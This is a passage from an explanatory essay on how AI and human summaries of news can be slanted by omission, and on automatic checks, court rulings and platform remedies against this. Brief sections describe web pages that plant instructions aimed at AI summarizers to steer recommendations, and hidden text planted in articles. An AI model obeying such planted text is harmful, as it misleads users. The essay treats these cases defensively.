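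This is a good argument for links, especially on paraphrased summaries, whose source can be hard to find by searching. The argument is weaker for omissions than for false claims. A critic can disprove an invented rise in shop takings with one quotation, but if the critic complains that the summary omits the parking spaces, the supporter can answer that every summary leaves something out. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* includes advice for publishers whose content its AI features misattribute, but that advice doesn't apply to the supporter's summary, which attributes every sentence correctly.

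The careful reader also has to see the same summary as everyone else. That works for a public post with room for replies, but less well for a chatbot, which may answer the same question differently each time, as Columbia Journalism Review points out. If a resident asks a chatbot about the bus lane, the conversation is private, so nobody else would notice a slanted summary.

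## Automatic checks and second summaries

A reader can compare a post summarizing an article with the article itself and reply with the objections the post left out. Software can make the same comparison in seconds, even for a private chatbot conversation that no other reader will see. So far, it is fairly good at finding statements the article doesn't support, but poor at noticing what a summary leaves out.

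### Whether the source supports each sentence

The most common automatic check tests whether the source entails each sentence of the summary, meaning that the sentence must be true if the source is. *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which software compares each sentence of a summary with the whole source and labels it supported or unsupported. The faithfulness score is the share of sentences labeled supported.

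Some checkers are small models trained only for this task, while others are general AI models given written instructions. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives a general model the source and a single sentence, with instructions to reject the sentence if it adds information, contradicts the source or draws an unsupported inference, and to reject it if in doubt.

The supporter's bus-lane summary passes easily because its three sentences are exact copies from the article. The checker tests each sentence separately, so it doesn't assess the choice to include these three and leave out the other seven.

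A strict checker might reject the AI-written version for saying "some shopkeepers complained", since the article reports lower takings and no complaints. But the campaigner could fix that by changing one word and keep the same selection of facts.

Entailment checks also make mistakes about unsupported claims, the fault they are supposed to catch. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), which studied AI summaries of clinical trials, the best entailment score had a correlation of only 0.30 with people's ratings of 51 summaries, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The match was weakest for unsupported claims. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found a moderate correlation for descriptions of hotels, and found general AI models unreliable as judges. *PrefixNLI* cites earlier work in which both kinds of checker agreed strongly with people. Performance evidently depends on the material, so anyone planning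 to use a checker on local news should first test it on local articles.

### Finding what is missing

Jachim and colleagues expected defenders to need more than tests of individual sentences. They suggested "baseline context checks", which would use numbers or linguistic features to detect drift in a summary's context, but they did not build one.

Jachim and colleagues' data suggest that a check based on tone would be weak. The software they used gave their *Hill* summaries almost identical scores for emotional tone. Scores for the *BuzzFeed News* summaries differed more, with 27.5 for the ordinary set, 19.5 for the liberal set and 22.3 for the conservative set. Such a check might have detected that both slanted sets were unusually negative, but not which way either leaned. They also scored only whole sets of summaries, because the software needs a lot of text to work well, so it could not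 have judged a single post.

A coverage check instead looks in the summary for the facts in the source. The simplest way is to ask an AI model whether anything important is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations, which many doctors now use AI tools to write. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one flaw. The flawed note omitted a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202.

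Eight versions of an AI judge then scored the notes. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when facts were added or altered, and in 50–63% when facts were omitted. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%. The best judge did somewhat worse when a fragment of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note (61%) than when the fact was completely gone (69%). For example, the fragment "Some shopkeepers complained" hints at the shops' losses without reporting them.

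In practice a judge would get one note at a time, with no complete version to compare it with. Telling the judges to look for missing information mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. Two of them flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues think this happens because an omission leaves no text for the model to examine.

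Changing the software's task helped more than changing the wording. When the software first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, it detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A more cautious version detected 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

Doctors, however, seem to catch omissions about as often as factual errors. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of each.

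Judges may do better on the bus-lane summary than these figures suggest, because it omits four objections, while each medical note omitted one fact. The eight judges also had no time to reason before answering, and a judge from another model family did better on single notes. But listing the facts and looking for each one does not by itself reveal a slant, as a comparison of several bus-lane summaries shows.

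| Summary | Sentences supported | Article's points covered | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter's (2, 3 and 6) | 100% | 3 of 10 | +60 for the lane |
| Opponent's (4, 5 and 7) | 100% | 3 of 10 | +60 against |
| One for, one against, one neutral | 100% | 3 of 10 | −6.7 for each side |
| Two for, two against, one neutral | 100% | 5 of 10 | 0 |

Three of the summaries have the same coverage, although only two are slanted. A tool that penalised every omission would mark down all four. *Focus On Facts* (2026) reports this problem in a measure trained to compare the facts in two texts. Experts gave a summary of a football story full marks for consistency with the article, but the measure gave it 0.45 out of 1 because the article contained details that the summary left out. To find a slant, the software must also decide which side each fact favours and compare the two sides' shares.

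### Measuring framing

Framing can come from wording as well as selection. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 AI systems had written of BBC News articles. One article covered a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. The human-written summary reported the finding, while one AI summary used the phrase "growing scandal".

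Three OpenAI models labelled each summary "framed" or "not framed", and the majority decided. To test these labels, an expert in framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries by hand and settled uncertain cases with a second expert. Pastorino and Moosavi then measured the agreement between the AI labels and the expert labels with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

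Suppose two residents sort the ten bus-lane sentences into "for", "against" and "neutral". One sorts them as in the original list. The other thinks the ambulance sentence is neutral, and counts the regional funding as a point against the lane because the town must pay the remaining third. They agree on eight of the ten sentences. Given how often each uses the three labels, they would be expected to agree on 34% of the sentences by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 0.70. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

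*Frame In, Frame Out* reports a kappa of 0.616 (0.61 in the abstract) for agreement between the models and the experts. If the models and the experts had each called half the summaries framed, this kappa would mean they agreed on about 81% of them. It does not measure how well two experts would agree with each other, because only one expert labelled the full set.

The AI labels were wrong often enough to need correcting. Experts saw framing in 77.8% of the summaries the models labeled "framed" and in 16.3% of those labeled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each "framed" label as 0.778 and each "not framed" label as 0.163, then averaged these values for each system, so every score must fall between 16.3% and 77.8%.

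Human-written summaries scored about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, scored higher than humans for politics, and many did for health and science. Systems with extra training on BBC summaries scored roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same systems without it. Some small models also scored low, but partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any angle.

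These rates show that framing is common and that training affects it. They don't show whether the framing was already in the article or which way a summary leans, so the supporter's and the opponent's bus-lane summaries could both count as framed. A one-sentence summary has to pick one aspect of a story, which may raise the rates for both people and machines. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The labels are better suited to comparing systems than to judging a single post, because the experts found no framing in more than a fifth of the summaries that the models labeled as framed.

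### Why people disagree about slant

The two residents read the same words and disagree because they care about different things, so more careful reading would not resolve this.

AI models may also disagree about which facts matter. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the importance of the same medical details, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.177). Two models given written grading rules reached 0.662, though the models and many of the details were different. Of the 32 grades given by two clinicians using the rules, 25 matched the existing grades and the other seven were one step away.

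A newspaper could write similar rules for its own articles, such as "Count a fact as favourable if it would make an undecided resident more likely to support the lane." Rules like this should make labels more consistent, but whoever writes them decides what counts as slant.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which examines AI summaries of large public consultations, warns that AI judges' assessments align only weakly with people's. Khatiwada and colleagues argue that measuring sentiment alone is also insufficient, because the choice of perspective affects how biased a text seems.

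Disagreement over a few sentences does not always change the verdict. The second resident counts only two of the article's ten points as favouring the lane, and two of the three in the supporter's summary. The skew is then 67 − 20 = +47 points instead of +60, still far from balanced. If the slant were milder, a similar disagreement could decide whether the summary passes.

### Changing how the tool writes

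An AI company can try to prevent a slant rather than detect it afterwards. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies for several kinds of distortion. The table gives their main results for Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, on 1,000 Amazon reviews. "Changed tone" is the share of summaries whose overall tone differed from the review's. "Favoured the beginning" is the share that resembled the first third of the review clearly more than the middle third.

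| Remedy | Changed tone | Favoured the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Adjust the randomness of word choice | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Summarise the beginning, middle and end separately | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Tell the model to be unbiased and cover everything | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Shuffle the sentences before summarising | 21.2% | 11.5% |

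The best result for tone is an improvement of 0.9 percentage points, or nine reviews in a thousand, which could easily be chance. All five remedies made the summaries resemble the whole review more closely on average, but also made them favour the beginning more often. That is odd for the remedy that gives each third of the text equal space, and it raises doubts about the measure. Alessa and colleagues conclude that targeted remedies can work, but no single remedy fixed everything.

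Making negative words less likely would be a poor choice for the bus-lane article. The objections are about lower takings, longer journeys and lost parking, so a tool that avoids negative words might produce something like the supporter's summary even if nobody asked for one. Summarising the article in three parts looks more promising, because three of the four objections are in the middle.

Telling the model to be unbiased takes almost no effort, but the gain on news interviews was also small: the rate of changed tone fell from 21.9% to 21.0%. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation more likely in science summaries, which is another reason not to rely on instructions alone.

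### Scoring sources against one another

Many AI summaries draw on several web pages, so one bad page can distort the whole answer. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) gives the example of someone asking what to do in Paris today. Three pages report a severe weather alert. Two others promote an outdoor amusement park and contain instructions aimed at AI models. An ordinary summarising tool may follow those instructions and recommend the park.

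Their method tries to identify unreliable pages without knowing the right answer:

1. The software divides the pages at random into two groups.
2. An AI model drafts a summary of one group and splits it into separate claims.
3. For every page in the other group, the model records whether the page supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The groups then swap roles, so no page influences the claims used to judge it.
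4. The software scores each page by how well its positions match those of the other pages.
5. It drops the pages that score below a threshold and writes the final summary from the rest.

The scoring rule in step 4 measures how often two pages agree on the same claim, then subtracts how often one page's position on a claim matches the other page's position on a different claim. Suppose half the claims are true, and two accurate pages take a position on all of them. They agree on every claim, and their positions on different claims match half the time by chance, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A page that contradicts every claim agrees with an accurate page half the time in both comparisons, so it scores zero.

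Jiang and colleagues prove that honest reporting gives a page the highest expected score, and that with enough claims, an author who wants to appear in the summary gains nothing from distortion. The proof assumes that the other pages are informative on average and that nothing except the truth makes two pages agree. Pages that copy one another break the second assumption. The proof also requires that the claims be independent of each other and that the AI model read each page's position correctly.

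The proof's most important assumption for slanted selection is that a page's omissions are a fixed feature, due for instance to its length, and not a choice. But the bus-lane supporter's strategy is to choose what to omit. Omissions do lower a page's score, because the page has fewer chances to agree with others. If a campaign page covers three claims in ten and the other pages are accurate and complete, its expected score is 0.15 when half the claims are true and 0.054 when 90% are. Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.06, so the page would pass in the first case and fail in the second. An honest page that covered equally few claims would get the same scores.

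The method did well against planted falsehoods. Jiang and colleagues created seven pages for each of about 2,400 questions from two datasets. Five pages had the correct answer, including one that was very brief, and two were unreliable. One unreliable page gave a plausible false answer, and the other contained text meant to manipulate the AI model.

| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
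|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of all the pages | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Instruction to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Keep only claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Score the pages and drop unreliable ones | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The conditions were favourable because accurate pages outnumbered bad ones by five to two. Four of the five accurate pages paraphrased the same reference answer, so they agreed more than independent web pages would. The small model that wrote the summaries may also have been easier to manipulate than today's leading systems.

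In another test, the researchers added four pages that contradicted every claim. Simple majority scoring then ranked a manipulative page above honest ones, while their method gave the four pages scores near zero. A harder test would use pages that all repeat the same false claims, because they would agree with each other claim by claim, as honest pages do.

### Chatbots and search summaries on foreign propaganda

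Real AI products already face planted falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For example, one of the second kind asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

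In mid-July, the researchers asked six chatbots and four search engines the 30 questions. The chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries on search pages did so more than half the time, but less often than the chatbots. Google's summaries corrected most of the stories, Bing's failed to correct most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

NPR also found that chatbots left a false story entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search links did, while AI search summaries did so more often. The comparison favors the links, because a page of results passed if even one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, though a reader might never click that link. Google objected that some of its "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative.

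A correction can also come too late in an answer. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a magazine that had never published it, and didn't warn until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Someone who stopped after three paragraphs would have missed the warning, just as someone who stops reading the bus-lane article early doesn't learn about the loss of parking.

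The test covered false stories but not slanted selections of true facts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI that applied a broader standard to four chatbots. About 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. So more than half of the answers had no factual error but still failed on bias or choice of sources. The two tests used different questions and standards, but they suggest that chatbots are better at rejecting a known falsehood than at selecting facts fairly.

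### Asking a second model

A reader who doubts a summary can ask for another one. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better answer when he asks a chatbot to look at the evidence again and take a "second whack" at the question. His advice is based on experience rather than an experiment, but trying it takes only a few seconds.

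Giving the second model the article helps. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that extra reasoning barely improved chatbots' fact-checking and web search gave inconsistent gains, but supplying good evidence improved it greatly. This matters more in a local dispute because, according to NPR, AI tools make more mistakes when reliable sources are scarce. The web may contain little about Mill Road apart from the newspaper's article and the campaigners' posts.

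The wording of the request also affects the summary. In January 2026, researchers at the ADM+S Centre in Australia compared Google searches about two conspiracy theories and found that searches worded the way a believer might word them brought up notably different AI summaries. A resident who asks "Why was the Mill Road trial a success?" may likewise get the supporter's case again. The language of the question can also have an effect. NPR describes research in *Nature* in which AI models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English.

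A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two tools each omit the shops' losses 30% of the time. If their omissions are independent, both will omit the losses 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 19.5%. If both tools always fail on the same articles, it is 30%, and the second summary adds nothing.

Evidence is mixed on how much bias models share. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that six commercial chatbots relied on different sets of news sources, so switching between them may bring in new facts. But a *Financial Times* analysis quoted by The Living Library found that GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek all nudged people towards the centre-left by similar amounts. A reader who consulted all three might take their agreement as confirmation of a view they all lean towards.

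Choosing a very different model is not a safe solution. In an August 2026 test by NewsGuard, seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct false pro-China claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). NewsGuard also found that Microsoft's Copilot, an American product, repeated a false claim about a petition in Taiwan and cited a site from a network of fake news outlets. When the reader can paste in the article, differences in web sources matter less, but a shared habit of skipping the middle would remain.

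Asking a model to improve a summary can also make it misleading. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) reports that AI writing tools systematically altered the direction of users' messages on contested topics. A resident who has a chatbot polish their balanced account of the bus-lane trial should therefore check that all the objections are still there.

### Asking for both sides

The most direct request is for the article's main points on each side. For the bus-lane article, a good answer would list four points for the lane and four against. Even an answer with only two of each would show that the supporter's summary had left something out. The request also makes the model look for objections, much as Fox and colleagues' method makes a judge look for particular facts.

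But a list with equal numbers of points for and against is a fair summary only if the source is roughly balanced. Suppose another article makes two points for a bus lane and eight against. If a summary lists two of each, half of its points favour the lane, compared with a fifth of the article's, so its skew is +30 percentage points.

Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, found a similar effect with online discussions. Their 144 participants read simulated political discussion threads, some with AI summaries. Written summaries of the arguments made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and participants changed their opinions less. Showing participants the percentage of commenters who agreed or disagreed, however, pulled them towards the majority view more strongly than the comments alone did.

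A written summary can hide how one-sided a discussion is, and a percentage can pressure readers to agree with the majority. Less opinion change is not always a bad result, since the majority in a one-sided thread may be wrong. The CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, a review that quotes the paper, adds that an AI model wrote the threads and that the participants were American. Real threads involving people the reader knows might have different effects.

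A reader could ask for an article's main points on each side and the share of the article that supports each side. That share describes the reporting, so it may create less pressure to conform than a figure for how many people hold each view, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Summaries may also affect whether anyone corrects them. In two experiments, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*) found that AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments but reduced engagement. If fewer people reply to a post, it is less likely that one of them will list the objections the summary left out.

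### Who would run the check

The supporter of the bus lane has no reason to publish an unfavourable test of the summary, and could even use a checker to make the slant harder to detect. If a platform flagged summaries with a skew above 20 points, the supporter could keep sentences 2 and 3 and add the date of the vote and the extra traffic in the side streets. The skew would fall from +60 to +10, so the platform wouldn't flag the summary, but it would still omit the shops' losses, the longer car journeys and the parking spaces.

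A platform could run the check on every post that links to an article, but false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 summaries are slanted and a checker is as accurate as the better of Fox and colleagues' two methods. It would flag about 18 of the slanted summaries and 59 of the fair ones, so about three out of four warnings would be wrong. These accuracy rates come from medical notes and could be better or worse for news. Fox and colleagues also found that thresholds set on their test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial products, so a platform would have to determine its own. A person could review the flagged posts, which would be much less work than reviewing every post.

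Jiang and colleagues' method costs about seven cents in computing per question at commercial prices, or $70,000 for a million searches. They suggest running it on a sample of searches and building up a record of which sources are reliable. That could suit a search company worried about manipulative web pages, but it would do nothing about the supporter's post, which wasn't written to get into search summaries.

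The newspaper could search social media for sentences from its article. This would easily find the supporter's copied summary but miss most paraphrases. Its software could then count the points on each side, and an editor could reply with any that are missing. A small local paper may not have the staff to do this for every story.

Readers can give the article and the summary to a tool of their choice and ask which important points are missing. The supporter can't influence this check, and it takes less time than reading the article. But readers have to open the article first, which few people do. Pasting the text into a chatbot might at least help those few check the whole article instead of its first few sentences.

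It is safer to give the tool a screenshot of the page, so that it can't mistake hidden text planted in the article for real support.

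## Duties on platforms and makers of summary tools

Most defences rely on readers to notice that something is missing and look for it. But someone who has only the supporter's bus-lane summary can't see the four objections it omits, while a company with the article can. Voitl and Roth make a similar point about AI search summaries in *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (2026), calling their framing "largely invisible to the user". They advise readers to avoid or switch off these summaries, but consider this only a limited first step.

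Another reason to shift the work to companies is that it saves time overall. If 1,000 people each spent 200 seconds reading the bus-lane article to check its summary, they would spend more than 55 hours in total. One editor could read the article in just over three minutes and add the missing objections to the summary for everyone.

Critics of such duties can reply that slant is a matter of judgement. For example, the two residents who sorted the article's sentences disagreed about how slanted the supporter's summary was. A law requiring balanced summaries would make a judge or regulator settle such disagreements, and a government could use that power against summaries it disliked.

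Free expression is a more serious objection. All three of the supporter's sentences are true, and campaigners routinely choose which facts to mention. Liability can also make companies too cautious. The German law firm TCI Law warns in *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* that the legally safest AI would never say anything negative about a company or person. Someone who asked such an AI whether a suspicious email was a scam would get no useful answer. It might also leave out the shops' lower takings and produce something close to the supporter's summary. A duty to add missing facts would threaten free expression less than a duty to remove true ones.

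A duty on toolmakers also can't cover a supporter who copies three sentences into a post by hand. The EU's duty to mark AI text doesn't cover this case either. Only the platform that carries the post could do anything about it.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court has rejected the argument that readers can check summaries for themselves. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ruled on 28 May on a complaint by a publishing house and its subsidiary about Google's AI Overviews. In January, Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for the house's online shop. The Overview for that search began by confirming the suspicion. It said the shop was known for dubious business practices, and linked the publishers to companies they had nothing to do with. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention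 the publishers.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and was liable only if someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The Munich court held that the Overviews were Google's own statements because they summarised the results in new words and a new structure, and included claims found on none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the algorithms, and it could have compared each Overview with its sources. German courts treat ordinary search results more leniently because people need them to use the internet and no company can check the whole web. The Munich court considered Overviews useful but not essential.

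Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. German law already applies this principle to front-page headlines and online teasers that make sense on their own. The judges added that an Overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Pew found that people rarely click these links, which supports the judges' view of how readers behave.

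The ruling is a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it planned to appeal, according to The Star's *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026). TCI Law says Google had one month to appeal, but doesn't know whether it did.

Other German courts have since reached different conclusions. In September, a court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning in a case about AI Mode, a part of Google's search that writes longer answers. AI Mode had attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, according to Pfitzer's *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026). However, Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a 1 June decision in which a Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as the search company's own statements, because users understand that the summaries draw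 on other websites. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not reputation, so the two approaches may not conflict directly.

### True statements that leave something out

The Munich ruling would do little about the supporter's summary. The court banned false statements of fact and opinions based on them, but noted that people must usually accept true statements, even damaging ones.

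It also refused to ban the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because readers could only infer this from the Overviews. Under German law, an implied claim can be unlawful only if it is a claim of fact that readers can hardly avoid inferring. Otherwise, speakers would have to anticipate and reject every possible inference. Many readers of the bus-lane summary may infer that the trial left nobody worse off, but they could read its three sentences without drawing that conclusion.

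Germany's Federal Court of Justice has gone further in some cases and treated deliberately incomplete reporting as untrue, according to Universität Greifswald's *Äußerungsrecht* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the law of public statements. One example is a report that invites readers to draw their own conclusions but conceals an essential fact that would give the matter a different weight. The press may still condense complicated events, and the harm to the person concerned must pass a minimum threshold. Austria's supreme court, the OGH, has also held that an incomplete account can be untrue if it creates a false impression.

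Suppose the bus-lane article had reported that the councillor in charge of the trial accepted a free trip from a bus company, and that an inquiry later cleared her. If a summary mentioned the trip but deliberately left out the inquiry, she might have a case. The actual summary accuses nobody, so it is hard to see who could sue. The eleven shopkeepers lost income, but omitting this from the summary doesn't damage their reputations. The rule is also a poor fit for latent bias, because a tool that skips the middle of an article doesn't conceal anything deliberately.

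### Correcting or withdrawing a summary on complaint

Companies sometimes act without a court order. In December 2024, some iPhones showed BBC readers an AI-written alert falsely claiming that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained that month, but Apple did not respond until January, when it promised to make the AI's role clearer, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. After further criticism, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps later that month.

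Apple brought back notification summaries for news apps in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26, its phone software. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could choose summaries by app category, and that news summaries appeared in italics with a label naming Apple's AI. Apple also said it had fixed problems that could cause confusion with headlines. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* adds that people who switched on news summaries could report concerns and saw a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

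Apple's suspension of news summaries protected every user from misleading ones but also removed the accurate ones. Its warning leaves readers to check summaries themselves. General warnings like this one did little good in Clayton and colleagues' experiment, so it may not help much.

The academic publisher Elsevier took several weeks to correct an error in an AI-generated summary. Times Higher Education's *AI summary 'trashed author's work' and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) describes the case of Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student who had studied radioactive particles left by British atomic tests in Australia. In March 2025, she found an AI-generated question-and-answer section below her paper's abstract. It described the study as based on three measurements, when there had been 51. She said she would throw out a paper in her field that had analysed only three samples. Elsevier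 corrected the section and later deleted it without telling her. The publisher said the section had been part of a short test, carried a clear AI label and linked to its sources so that users could verify it. A colleague who reported similar errors in a summary of his own paper never heard back from the journal.

| Summary | Complaint | First response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overview, Munich | 2 February 2026 | Told the publishers to use an online form | Court injunction after 115 days |
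| Google AI Mode, Aachen | 28 August 2026 | Declined to act | Court order after 27 days |
| Apple news alert | December 2024 | Promised clearer labelling in January | Suspended the feature in January 2025 |
| Elsevier question-and-answer section | Author found the error in March 2025 | Not reported | Corrected after several weeks, then deleted |

These delays matter when a decision has a fixed date. Suppose an AI search tool produced the supporter's three sentences on 20 April and a shopkeeper complained the same day. Even if the law covered omissions, an order at the Aachen pace would arrive on 17 May, five days after the council's vote. At the Munich pace, it would arrive on 13 August.

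All four complaints concerned false statements. The Aachen court observed that Google would have discovered its mistake if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. The check that the Munich court had in mind, comparing an Overview with its sources, would miss the omission in the bus-lane summary because the sources support everything the summary says. A complaint could make such an omission easier to check. Software often misses a gap that nobody has pointed out, but a shopkeeper who writes "You left out the lower takings at eleven shops" gives the company a specific fact to look up in the article. The company would still have to decide whether the missing fact was important enough to add.

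A slant can enter a summary in three ways, and a complaint to the toolmaker works best against latent bias. It can also work against text planted in a source, if the investigator looks at the page as people see it, without the hidden text. A complaint has no effect on sentences that someone copied by hand. Nobody but the reader is likely to complain about a summary in a private chatbot conversation.

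Correcting one summary also may not prevent similar errors in later ones. The doctor in Aachen found similar texts when he added other search terms. In Munich, Google's later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company, but the court still saw a risk that the old claims would return. Neither order required Google to notify people who had already read the false statements.

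### Letting publishers opt out

A publisher that wants to prevent AI summaries of its articles can add an instruction to a page's code. The instruction takes effect after the search company's software next fetches the page, which can be anywhere from hours to weeks later. Google's long-standing "nosnippet" instruction keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews, but also removes the ordinary preview below the link. In January 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of its AI features without leaving ordinary search.

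An opt-out guards against misleading omissions as well as false statements because it stops both fair and unfair summaries. If the local newspaper used one, a search tool that respected it could not produce a slanted summary of the bus-lane article. But the supporter could still copy sentences by hand or paste the article into a chatbot. An opt-out also would not stop people from planting text on their own pages, since they want AI tools to read it.

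Opting out could even make an answer about the bus lane more one-sided. Suppose a search tool draws on the newspaper's article and two campaign pages that each make three points for the lane. Ten of the 16 points in these sources favour the lane. If the newspaper opts out, all six remaining points favour it. The search page would still show an Overview built from other sources, so people might be no more likely to open the newspaper's article.

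In the Elsevier case, the publisher itself ran the tool, so a right for publishers to opt out would not have helped Williams-Hoffman. She would have needed her own right to refuse the summary or to approve it first. If she had reviewed it, she would probably have noticed at once that the figure of three measurements was wrong.

### Context notes written by readers

A note under the supporter's post could reach the people who see the post, even though the supporter used no AI tool. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can propose such notes through Community Notes. A note becomes public only after enough contributors who have tended to disagree in the past rate it helpful. The form for proposing a note includes missing context as a reason a post is misleading, so the system covers omissions as well as false statements. The post stays up, which largely avoids the objection about removing true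 sentences.

The need for agreement makes the system slow. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied 40,078 posts on X for which volunteers had proposed notes. They estimated that a note reduced reposts by 46% after it appeared, but by only 12% over the post's whole life. Based on these averages, about three quarters of the reposting seems to have happened before the note appeared (1 − 12 ÷ 46 = 0.74). If views of the supporter's post followed the same pattern, about 740 of every 1,000 viewers would see it without the note. The study did not measure whether notes corrected anyone's impression.

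For the bus-lane post, volunteers could propose a note that lists the missing objections, and anyone with access to the article could confirm it in a few minutes. But a dispute about one road may attract too few raters for the note to appear before the vote, and some supporters of the lane may rate the note unhelpful. However, requiring raters to agree would make it harder for opponents to attach a slanted note.

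Notes can also correct an AI tool's summary, including one that repeats planted text, but only if someone posts that summary publicly. They can't correct a chatbot's private answer or an Overview on a search page. When a note appears on a post, X notifies people who had already liked, reposted or replied to the post, but not those who only read it.
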